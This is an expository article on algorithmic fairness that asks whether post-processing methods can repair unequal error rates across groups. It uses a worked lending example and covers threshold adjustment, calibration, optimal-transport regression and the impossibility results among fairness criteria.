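# Whether unfair model outputs can be repaired after training by calibration, threshold adjustment or ensembling

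## What makes a model's outputs unfair, and what would repairing them mean?

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how predictive models treat social groups, such as races, sexes or age bands, and what to do when the treatment is unequal. Banks, courts, hospitals and colleges use these models to help decide who gets a loan, bail, medical treatment or an adviser's time. A model that performs well on average can still make mistakes that mostly harm one group. People often notice this when the model is already finished. Retraining it may be expensive, and if a vendor owns it, they may be unable to retrain it. They can usually still change how its outputs are used, by rescaling the scores, moving the cut-off for a positive decision, or averaging the predictions with those of other models. Whether this repairs the unfairness depends first on what "unfair"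 and "repair" mean.

### A lender with two groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. A model trained on past loans gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as the probability of repayment. For simplicity, the model produces only three different scores. The counts below are fictitious and include outcomes for applicants the lender would turn away, which no real lender has.

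| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 225 | 600 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 15 | 200 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 500 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose actual outcome is positive. Here "positive" means repayment, so the base rate is 60% in group A and 50% in group B.

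To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a threshold and approves everyone above it. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a repaid loan earns 3 units of money and a default loses 7, a loan to someone who repays with probability p is worth 3p − 7(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is above 0.7. The lender therefore sets the threshold at 0.7 and approves only the applicants scored 0.9. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) models the same kind of lender using a sample of 301,536 real American credit scores, with a break-even repayment rate of 82%.

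The true positive rate is the share of actual repayers whom the lender approves. It is 60% in group A (360 of 600) and 36% in group B (180 of 500). The false positive rate is the share of actual defaulters whom the lender approves. It is 10% in group A (40 of 400) and 4% in group B (20 of 500). A creditworthy person in group B is therefore much more likely to be denied a loan than one in group A (64% against 40%).

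### Four definitions of equal treatment

Write D = 1 for approval, Y = 1 for repayment, S for the score and G for the group.

Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same percentage of applicants from each group, so a lender that approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B fails. Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender can satisfy this definition by picking borrowers carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as the percentages match. They also objected that if the groups repay at different rates, the definition rules out even a perfect predictor, which would approve exactly the people who will repay.

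Their own proposals look at people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

In words, people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds adds the same demand for people who would default, so that false positive rates match as well:

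P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The lender fails both, with 60% against 36% among repayers and 10% against 4% among defaulters. A perfect predictor would pass both.

Calibration within groups concerns the score and not the decision. It requires that among the members of a group scored s, a share s turn out positive:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

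The lender's model passes this test. Among applicants scored 0.9, 360 of 400 in group A and 180 of 200 in group B repay, which is 90% in each group. The repayment rates for scores of 0.5 and 0.1 also match the scores exactly in both groups. The model fails the other three fairness tests, however. The numbers are fictitious, but *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) shows that the criteria can conflict.

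All four definitions count decisions and outcomes but don't measure how a decision affects the person who receives it. A loan, for example, helps someone who can repay it but may ruin someone who cannot. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) therefore uses a more general form, which assigns a benefit or harm to each combination of decision and outcome and compares the group averages. Demographic parity is the special case in which every approval is worth 1 and every refusal 0.

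### Where one can intervene

People choose what to predict, gather data and labels (the recorded outcomes the model learns from), train a model, and then use its outputs. A fairness intervention can come at any of these steps.

Work on the data includes reweighting cases, correcting them, generating artificial ones and collecting more. According to *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021), this may remove the root cause of unfairness. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that cleaning can also destroy legitimate patterns the model needs. Training-time methods add a fairness constraint to the learning process, usually as a penalty on unequal treatment. They require access to the training process, and many suit only one type of model. "Upstream change" covers both kinds of work, as well as changing what the model is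 trained to predict.

Post-processing changes a trained model's scores or decisions without retraining it. Most commonly, the decision-maker sets a separate threshold for each group and sometimes decides at random for people near the threshold. Choosing the thresholds requires some past cases with known outcomes. After that, the method needs only each new person's score and group, so it works on any classifier already in production, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes.

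Calibration adjusts scores until they match observed frequencies. If 60% of applicants in group B with a score of 0.5 repaid their loans, the lender would change their scores to 0.6. This can move people across a threshold, but it doesn't help the lender distinguish between two people in the same group who had the same score.

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models by averaging or voting. Models trained on the same task often disagree about particular people, and averaging evens out the disagreements. Once the models exist, choosing how much weight each one gets is a way to adjust outputs, and *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) treats it that way. An ensemble still takes more work than changing a threshold, because someone has to train the extra models.

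### What "repair" can mean

Suppose the lender wants to close the gap in true positive rates. It can raise group B's rate by approving 240 of the 600 group-B applicants scored 0.5, chosen at random because their scores are identical. Half of them repay, which brings the number of group-B repayers with loans to 300 out of 500, or 60%. Or it can lower group A's rate by refusing 160 of the 400 group-A applicants scored 0.9, again at random, which leaves 216 of group A's 600 repayers with loans, or 36%. Both options satisfy equal opportunity, so both count as repair if repair means closing the measured gap.

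Both repairs reduce earnings, which were 1,200 units across the two groups under the original policy. Lending to 240 more people in group B costs 480 units, and turning away 160 good prospects in group A costs 320. Which repair does less damage depends on how errors are counted, because the refusals lose less money but do worse on accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right. The extra loans go to people with a score of 0.5, for whom approving and refusing are wrong equally often, so accuracy doesn't change. The refusals turn 144 right decisions into wrong ones and only 16 wrong ones into right ones.

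A more ambitious repair would recover that loss. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the highest accuracy attainable at each permitted size of gap. A lender whose policy falls short of the frontier can find a better policy that raises accuracy without widening the gap. Once it reaches the frontier, it can improve further only by moving the frontier, which requires a better score. The frontier also matters in court because, as Wilms and Heitz note, a discrimination case may depend on whether the decision-maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality.

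Neither the gap nor the price determines whether the lender still wrongs anyone. If it takes the cheaper option, no one else in group B gets a loan, and 144 people in group A who would have repaid lose theirs. If it chooses borrowers by lottery, 120 people in group B take on debts they will not repay, and 180 others with the same score who would have repaid are denied loans. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as a name for repairs that make the metrics on an institution's dashboard converge while the burden of errors on each group persists or grows. It studies the software that colleges buy to predict which students will not finish. Advisers there see a list of names, not the equalized odds metric, and a struggling student who is not on the list gets no call.

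Hardt and colleagues offer their criteria as a way to find problems that need a closer look, and they warn against treating a satisfied criterion as proof of fairness. So repairing a model's outputs may close the gap between groups and recover part of the lost accuracy without undoing the unfairness to the people affected.

### Two opposing theses

One school of thought holds that only changes upstream of a model's outputs can remove unfairness that comes from its data and labels. In its strongest form, this view accepts that post-processing can close almost any gap between groups, but denies that this removes the unfairness, because outputs cannot contain information that the data lacked. A post-processing rule uses only the score and group membership. If a credit model gives the same score to people who differ in whether they would repay, the rule can shift errors between groups or assign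 them at random, but it cannot identify who would have repaid.

*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) gives the extreme case. A lender wants borrowers with at least a 0.7 chance of repaying. In group A, every score is 0 or 1 and is always right. In group B, everyone scores 0.5 and half of them repay. The score is calibrated in both groups, yet a threshold of 0.7 admits every good borrower in group A and none in group B, and no threshold can separate group B's good borrowers from its bad ones. The lender in the table has a milder version of this problem, with 600 people in group B scoring 0.5, compared with 450 in group A. Either group B is less predictable, or information about its members was lost at some point in producing the score. Garg and colleagues add that it can be hard, perhaps impossible, to tell which.

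A model's developer can deliberately leave out relevant information. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky areas. The remedy is to put income and credit history back into the data.

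In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's errors into three parts: noise, which remains even for the best possible predictor given the recorded features; bias, which arises when the type of model fits the group badly; and variance, which depends on which cases happened to be in the training sample. More cases can reduce variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias. Where noise differs between groups, only new variables help. Without them, errors can be equalized only by making predictions worse than the best available. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should respond to small samples and missing variables by collecting data rather than constraining the model. Their argument leaves aside label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcomes that differs by group. Label bias gives the upstream school a further reason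 for doubt.

The opposing thesis is that setting thresholds on a good score is enough. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) advise anyone who wants equal error rates to do the following: "Take the best available unconstrained model and optimize over group-specific thresholds." The ideal score is the Bayes-optimal one, the true probability of the outcome given everything the model is allowed to see. It already contains everything the features can reveal about who will repay. A fairness constraint added during training adds no information about anyone, so it cannot produce better decisions than well-chosen thresholds would. Wilms and Heitz argue for the broadest version of the thesis, that for a wide family of fairness measures, the best trade-offs all consist of group-specific thresholds on the probability of success, regardless of when the designer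 intervened. For some measures the threshold can even be an upper limit, which favours the less promising candidates.

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend using a single threshold for everyone. They argue that people who pose similar risks should be treated similarly, based on the most accurate risk estimates possible. By that standard, the lender in the table needs no repair at the output stage, and its unequal true positive rates are expected from accurate scores when groups differ in risk. Cruz and Hardt take no position on whether error rates should be equalized.

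These positions conflict less directly than they seem to. A Bayes-optimal score is optimal only for the recorded features, so group B's many scores of 0.5 could be Bayes-optimal even if one more variable would separate them into higher and lower scores. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. Corbett-Davies and Goel insist on carefully defining and measuring what the model predicts, and Hardt and colleagues, who developed the post-processing method, advise using it only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. The remaining dispute is over how often the scores institutions actually have are good enough for thresholds to work, and how far to trust the labels used to check those scores.

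## How does adjusting decisions after training close a gap in error rates?

The standard procedure for equalizing error rates without retraining comes from Hardt and colleagues. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that researchers often apply it before they consider other objectives or trade-offs.

### Which error rates are within reach

Hardt and colleagues replace the model's decisions with those of a new rule, which they call a derived predictor. The rule uses the model's output, the person's group and sometimes a random draw. It does not use income, credit history or any other feature directly, so two people in the same group with the same model output always have the same chance of a positive decision.

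In the simplest case the model gives only a yes or a no. The rule then has two settings for each group: the share p of positive predictions that it keeps, and the share q of negative predictions that it turns positive. If the model's true positive rate in a group is T and its false positive rate is F, the new rates are

T′ = pT + q(1 − T)

F′ = pF + q(1 − F)

Each choice of p and q gives a point on a plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Setting both to 0 refuses everyone and gives the point (0, 0), and setting both to 1 approves everyone and gives (1, 1). Keeping every prediction gives the model's own point (F, T), and reversing every prediction gives (1 − F, 1 − T). All other settings are mixtures of these four, so a derived predictor can reach exactly the points in the four-sided region with these corners.

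Equalized odds requires both groups to sit at the same point, which must therefore lie in the overlap of their two regions. The overlap is never empty, because a lottery that ignores the model is open to both groups. Finding the best point in it is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the cost and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Here there are four unknowns, a p and a q for each group:

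minimize the sum over groups of w[c₁π(1 − T′) + c₂(1 − π)F′]

subject to T′ and F′ being the same in both groups, and every p and q lying between 0 and 1

In this formula, w is the group's share of the population, π is its base rate, c₁ is the loss from refusing someone who deserved approval, and c₂ is the loss from approving someone who did not. Equal opportunity does not require the condition on F′.

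Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people each have a base rate of one half, and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. The model has true and false positive rates of 0.9 and 0.2 in group A, and of 0.7 and 0.3 in group B. B's region lies entirely inside A's, so the overlap is simply B's region, and its most accurate point is the one where B already is. B's predictions stay as they are. To bring A to the same point, the rule must satisfy

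0.9p + 0.1q = 0.7

0.2p + 0.8q = 0.3

The solution is p ≈ 0.76 and q ≈ 0.19, so the rule keeps about 76% of A's positive predictions and changes about 19% of its negative ones to positive, choosing at random in both cases. A's accuracy falls from 85% to 70%, while B's stays at 70%. The rule reverses about 217 of the 1,000 decisions in group A, about 184 of which had been right. Group B gains nothing from this, which is a common objection to repairs of this kind.

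Equal opportunity reduces accuracy less here. A's true positive rate must still come down to 0.7, but its false positive rate is not constrained. The rule keeps 78% of A's positive predictions, changes the rest to negative, and keeps all the negative ones. A's false positive rate drops to about 0.16, and its accuracy is 77%.

### What a full score adds

A yes/no prediction doesn't distinguish someone who barely passed from someone who passed easily, so the rule above has to choose at random whose prediction to change. If the rule can use the underlying score, it can change the borderline cases first.

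For each group, one can plot the false and true positive rates that every possible threshold would produce. The result is the group's ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic"). It runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that nobody passes, to (1, 1), where everybody does. A higher curve means that the score separates future repayers from future defaulters better. A rule can also mix two thresholds, using one with some probability and the other the rest of the time, which reaches any point on the straight line between two points of the curve. The attainable region is therefore everything between the diagonal and the curve, with any dents in the curve filled in. (Points below the diagonal are worse than guessing, so nobody wants them.)

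Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so it can be met without randomizing decisions if each group's ROC curve has no jumps. Each group can then reach any true positive rate at some threshold. The decision-maker picks a common rate and uses the threshold that produces it in each group. The lowest achievable loss is a convex function of that rate, so a simple search finds the rate that minimizes it.

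Equalized odds is harder, because the two groups' curves may meet only at their ends. Where they do cross, each group can have a single threshold, though the error rates there may be poor. Everywhere else, the best common points lie on the lower of the two curves. The group with the lower curve gets an ordinary threshold. The group with the higher curve has to do worse than its scores allow, which takes two thresholds. Everyone above the upper one is approved, everyone below the lower one is refused, and those in between are approved at random with a fixed probability. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, get the same effect by adding noise to the better-predicted group's scores until its curve drops to meet the other.

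If the hypothetical lender with three scores approves only applicants scored 0.9, its false and true positive rates are 0.10 and 0.60 in group A, and 0.04 and 0.36 in group B. With so few scores, the ROC curves consist of straight segments, which cross at a false positive rate of 0.064 and a true positive rate of 0.384. To give both groups these rates, the lender uses a lottery to approve 256 of the 400 group-A applicants scored 0.9. In group B, it approves all 200 applicants scored 0.9 and, by lottery, 24 of the 600 scored 0.5. Its earnings fall from 1,200 units to 864, slightly below the 880 it earned under the cheaper route to equal opportunity. The lender needs lotteries here because the score is coarse. With a finely graded score, both groups could reach a crossing point with one threshold each.

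### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues applied these rules to their 2003 sample of American credit scores, which covers four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. They defined a defaulter as someone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so approving a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would repay. They then worked out the most profitable policy under each of five rules.

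| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, set for profit alone | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white applicants. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy, but equalized odds does not, because white defaulters would then be refused more reliably than other defaulters. The lender therefore has to classify every group as poorly as the one whose defaults are hardest to predict. Under equalized odds it also lends more cautiously, and people who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan in all four groups.

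With a single threshold for all groups, black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would have repaid. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. Hardt and colleagues regard the profit lost by closing this gap as partly an advantage, because the lender bears the loss and can recover it by predicting better. A lender that only maximizes profit has little reason to learn to assess a small group well.

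These percentages describe one data set and were calculated as if its score distributions were known exactly. The outcome, default on any account, is also a loose proxy for what a lender cares about. An 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on an individual new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

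### Why a good score is enough

If the score is Bayes-optimal, a fair rule that uses all the model's features can do no better than one that uses only score and group. Any rule that satisfies equalized odds using every feature can be converted into one that depends only on score and group. For each applicant, the new rule picks a random substitute from the people with the same group and score, and gives the applicant the decision the old rule would give the substitute. Because their scores are the same, applicant and substitute have the same probability of repaying, so every combination of group, outcome and decision stays as frequent as before. The new rule therefore has the same error rates and the same expected loss.

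Real scores are only approximately Bayes-optimal. For these, Hardt and colleagues prove that the best derived predictor satisfies

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under the criterion + 2√2 · d

when no single mistake costs more than 1. The distance d compares the model's score with the Bayes-optimal one. Take any threshold, and among the people in one group with one outcome, find the share that each score places above it. The largest difference between the two shares, over all thresholds, groups and outcomes, is d. If d is 0.01, the repaired model's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points above the best that any fair rule could achieve.

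The proof is geometric. The ideal policy is a single point on the plot, which both groups can reach with the Bayes-optimal score. Applying the same thresholds to the model's score moves each group's point by at most d along each axis, and so by at most √2 · d in a straight line. If the two groups' points now differ, sliding one toward (0, 0) and the other toward (1, 1) brings them together at a point that both groups can reach, at most 2d from the ideal. A move across the plot changes the expected loss by at most √2 times its length, so the expected loss at this shared point is within 2√2 · d of the ideal policy's.

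The guarantee compares the repaired model only with other rules that satisfy the same criterion and can use the same features, so the repaired model can still be inaccurate, and the repair can greatly reduce accuracy. Nobody can measure d directly, because nobody observes the Bayes-optimal score. If the score is poor, the method can lose much more accuracy than a fair model has to.

### Demographic parity by moving the scores

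Demographic parity doesn't involve outcomes, so the repair is simpler. For a yes/no decision, the decision-maker approves the same share of each group, starting with the group's highest-scoring members. The three-score lender earns 800 units at any common approval rate between 20% and 40%, because each extra loan to a group-A applicant scored 0.9 earns 2 units and the matching loan to a group-B applicant scored 0.5 loses 2.

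Many models produce a number that people use directly, such as a salary estimate. Parity then has to hold at every cut-off, so the whole distribution of predictions must be the same in each group. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) sets out the repair in three steps: estimate the distribution of predictions in each group, find a common distribution close to all of them, and move each group's predictions onto it with as little change as possible. The last step is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. The common distribution is a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of distributions that minimizes the average squared distance predictions have to move.

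Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derived a formula for the best predictor under this constraint, meaning the one with the smallest mean squared error. Write f(x, s) for the original optimal prediction for a person with features x in group s. Let F be the function that converts a prediction into a rank within a group, let Q be the function that converts a rank back into a prediction, and let p be a group's share of the population. The fair prediction is

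g(x, s) = Σ p(s′) · Q(s′)[F(s)(f(x, s))], summed over all groups s′

The adjustment takes a person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and averages those predictions, weighted by group size. Suppose group 1 makes up 30% of candidates and group 2 the other 70%. The predicted market salary at the 80th percentile is $40,000 in group 1 and $50,000 in group 2. After the adjustment, a candidate at the 80th percentile of either group has a predicted salary of 0.3 × 40,000 + 0.7 × 50,000, or $47,000. The order of candidates within each group doesn't change.

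In 2020 Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on five data sets. One covered 1,994 American communities, and the task was to predict violent crime rates without a dependence on race. With an ordinary random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the largest difference between the two groups' cumulative distributions was 0.45. Post-processing cut it to 0.08, but the mean squared error rose from 0.020 to 0.033. On a data set of Portuguese school grades, the difference between the sexes fell from 0.45 to 0.02, and the error rose proportionally less, from 3.59 to 4.18. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that post-processing an optimal ordinary regression can achieve the best worst-case accuracy possible under the constraint, so researchers can work on better ordinary regression and convert the result afterwards.

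The same mathematics covers decisions among two or more categories. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) showed that the lowest error rate possible under demographic parity is the least error that results from moving each group's scores onto a common distribution of decisions. The paper also proved a counterpart to the near-optimality theorem: with an imperfect score, the repaired classifier's error rate exceeds the minimum by at most the average gap between the model's class probabilities and the true ones, summed over the classes. If the score is calibrated within each group, the repaired classifier is the best that can be derived from that score under demographic parity.

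*Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that edits a finished list of decisions. It can change refusals to approvals in the disadvantaged group and approvals to refusals in the other group. Each change carries a penalty based on how far the new decision departs from the model's score. The algorithm sorts both kinds of change by penalty, lists the combinations that just reach the fairness target, and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. It can also keep the total number of approvals within a cap, which matters to an employer with a fixed number of posts. On five data sets and five types of classifier, it struck the best balance between accuracy and parity of the methods compared. An older method changes decisions only for people whose scores fall within a band around the threshold, approving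 everyone there in the disadvantaged group and refusing everyone there in the other. This older method kept more accuracy but left larger gaps.

### Closing only part of the gap

Exact equality is rarely necessary, and closing the last part of the gap tends to reduce accuracy the most. Relaxing the linear program means replacing "the same rate in both groups" with "rates that differ by at most α", where α is a tolerance such as 0.05. Xian and Zhao handle demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, with any tolerance, in a single linear program. A tolerance can also remove the need for lotteries, which some people will see as unfair because two applicants with identical files may get different answers.

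For numerical predictions, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, proved that the best partly fair predictor is a weighted average of the original prediction and the fully fair one. They calculate that removing half of the unfairness adds less than 9% of the error that a full repair would add. But they measure unfairness as a squared distance, so halving it still leaves the groups' predictions about 71% as far apart as before. In plain distance, closing a fraction c of the gap adds c² of the full repair's added error. Closing half of the gap therefore adds only a quarter of that error, and the first steps toward fairness add relatively little.

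*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) relaxes demographic parity in another way. It requires the groups' score distributions to match only at a few chosen score levels, such as the cut-offs for different interest rates, and lets them differ between those levels.

A decision rule can also meet several fairness criteria at once, within tolerances. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) again use the geometry of ROC curves, searching each group's attainable region for the best combination of rates that meets all the constraints. They then build a rule that achieves those rates while changing as few of the model's decisions as possible. On two standard data sets, one on criminal reoffending and one on incomes, they satisfied approximate demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision (the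 same share of positive decisions is correct in each group) together. The loss of accuracy was close to the theoretical minimum.

### What the method needs

The decision-maker must know each person's group when making the decision, and the law may forbid using it. If group membership is unknown, a second model can estimate it. In Xian and Zhao's version for demographic parity, someone with a 70% estimated probability of belonging to group A faces a weighted average of the two groups' thresholds, with 70% of the weight on group A's and 30% on group B's. Errors in the estimates leave part of the gap open unless the group predictor is multicalibrated, meaning its probabilities are right on average among people with the same predictions. In their experiments, models given the true group usually reached smaller gaps than models using estimates.

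Equal opportunity and equalized odds also require past cases with recorded outcomes in every group, to calculate true positive rates. Demographic parity requires only scores and group membership. *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025) presents free software for the transport method. The software doesn't need outcomes, which makes it easier to add to a system already in use, and it can correct for several attributes, such as sex and race, one after another.

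The third requirement is enough cases in the smallest group. Suppose a lender has records of 100 repayers in that group and estimates a true positive rate of 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 9 points higher or lower. A repair that closes the gap in these records may leave a gap of that size among new applicants. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,000 repayers. If the group makes up 5% of applicants and half of them repay, the lender needs about 80,000 records. Equalized odds also requires a similar number of defaulters.

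The theoretical results follow the same square-root pattern. For the transport method, Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected remaining difference between two groups' distributions is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of cases in the smaller group. This bound holds for any model and any population, but it is loose. With 10,000 cases it is 0.06, and with 100 it is 0.6, which guarantees almost nothing. Xian and colleagues suspected that too little data was the main reason their method fell short of exact parity on tasks with many groups and classes. Combining attributes makes the shortage worse, since two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands already produce 40 groups.

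Small samples cause the most trouble when tolerances are tight, because the rule then fits noise in the sample. Xian and Zhao found that in these cases accuracy drops faster, while the improvement in fairness may not carry over to new cases. Jiang and Dobriban warn that with few cases there may be no thresholds that satisfy the constraints. The settings also go out of date. If a lender later decides to approve more people, it has to recalculate the thresholds, because lowering them all by the same amount would make the groups' error rates diverge again.

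## Does calibrating a model's scores make it fairer?

Calibration changes a model's scores so that, for example, 70% of the people scored 0.7 turn out positive. Threshold adjustment changes only the decisions based on the scores. All the common calibration methods learn the correction from past cases with known outcomes, preferably cases the model did not see in training.

### Three ways to calibrate a score

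Many classifiers compute a number z, which can take any value, and convert it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The number z is the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so z is ln 9, or about 2.2.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to the past cases and replaces the score with

s′ = 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b)))

The number b moves all the scores up or down, and a spreads them out or pulls them together. Temperature scaling divides z by a single fitted number, T. If T is 2, odds of 9 to 1 become odds of 3 to 1, so a score of 0.9 falls to 0.75, a score of 0.1 rises to 0.25, and 0.5 stays the same. A T above 1 suits a model whose scores are too extreme. Isotonic regression sorts the past cases by score and finds the step function that best fits their outcomes without ever going down. If equal numbers of people scored 0.4 and 0.5,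 and 50% of the first group but only 40% of the second turn out positive, both groups get a new score of 0.45.

All three adjustments are monotone, which means they never reverse the order of two people's scores, although isotonic regression can create ties. (Platt scaling is monotone only if a is positive, which it will be for any useful model.) Applying the same adjustment to everyone therefore adds no points to any group's ROC curve. If the lender keeps its threshold at 0.7, more or fewer people may pass, but the lender could have got the same result by keeping the old scores and moving the threshold for everyone.

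Calibrating each group separately can change how people in different groups rank against each other, though the ranking within each group still stays the same. This has the same effect as setting a separate threshold on each group's old scores, so that every threshold corresponds to the same real probability.

Separate calibration needs enough past cases in each group. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) compared predictions with the known true risks of simulated patients. In one scenario, the predictions of a model developed on 500 patients were off by 0.015 on average. After he recalibrated them on 100 new patients with a version of Platt scaling, they were off by 0.035. With 500 new patients, the same correction did no harm and sometimes helped a little. Isotonic regression did worst at both sample sizes because a more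 flexible curve follows more of the noise. A group with only 100 recorded outcomes may well be better off without its own correction.

### Why equally reliable decisions make unequal errors

The lender's scores are calibrated in both groups, and its error rates still differ. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that explains why:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

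FPR is the false positive rate and p is the group's base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive decisions that are correct. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of actual positives who receive a negative decision, so 1 − FNR is the true positive rate.

The identity comes from counting. A group of N people has Np actual positives, of whom Np(1 − FNR) receive a positive decision. For every correct positive decision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying Np(1 − FNR) by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the N(1 − p) actual negatives gives the false positive rate.

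Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants who are likely to reoffend, so that "positive" now means reoffending. In both groups, 70% of flags are correct (PPV = 0.7) and the tool misses 30% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.3). Each group has 1,000 defendants, but the base rate is 0.5 in the first and 0.3 in the second. In the first group, the tool correctly flags 350 of 500 reoffenders. Those are 70% of its flags, so it also wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.30. In the second group, it correctly flags 210 of 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 others, a rate of about 0.13. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though flags are equally reliable in both.

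The court can equalize the false positive rates only by letting one of the other quantities differ between the groups. If the tool lowered the first group's rate to 0.13 while 70% of its flags were still correct, it would flag only 150 of that group's 500 reoffenders and miss the other 70%, compared with 30% in the second group.

The lender faces the same choice. In each group, 90% of approved applicants repay, so its approvals are equally reliable. It could equalize the true positive rates by approving another 240 people in group B. Its scores would stay calibrated, and calibrated scores are a good starting point for this adjustment. But only 300 of the 440 approved applicants in group B would repay, or 68%, so approvals would be less reliable in group B than in the other group.

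### Calibration and a single error rate

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about scores rather than thresholded decisions. It concerns three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for actual positives, and equal average scores across groups for actual negatives. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because they can all hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

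Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, gave a short geometric proof. Let u be the average score of a group's actual negatives, and let v be the average amount by which its actual positives fall short of a score of 1. Both are 0 for a perfect model. If the score is calibrated, a share s of the people scored s are positive and a share 1 − s are negative. Per person at that score, the negatives add s(1 − s) to the group's total for u, and the positives add s(1 − s) to its total for v. The two totals are therefore equal:

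(1 − p) · u = p · v

On a plot of u against v, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin. The group's base rate sets the line's slope, so the lines for two groups with different base rates meet only at the origin, where the prediction is perfect.

Pleiss and colleagues showed that one of the two error rates can still be equalized across groups by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because, on average, those members turn out positive at the base rate.

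Suppose the lender wants people who would repay to have the same average score in both groups. Their average shortfall v is 0.27 in group A and 0.372 in group B. If everyone in group A received the base rate of 0.6, its shortfall would be 0.4. The share of group A that has to lose its scores is

α = (0.372 − 0.27) / (0.4 − 0.27) ≈ 0.78

The lender would have to replace 78% of group A's scores with 0.6. The average score of defaulters in group A would then rise from 0.405 to 0.558, while group B's stayed at 0.372, so the gap between defaulters in the two groups would become much wider. If the lender kept its threshold of 0.7, everyone rescored to 0.6 would fall below it. The lender would approve about 86 people in group A instead of 400, so equal average scores would not bring equal chances of a loan.

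Pleiss and colleagues call their method unsatisfactory because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and it chooses at random whose information to ignore. They also proved that no alternative has lower error if the original scores are the best available and the result must be calibrated. Under those conditions, another method could at most distribute the harm differently within the group. An imperfect calibrated score cannot equalize two different error measures across groups unless their base rates are equal.

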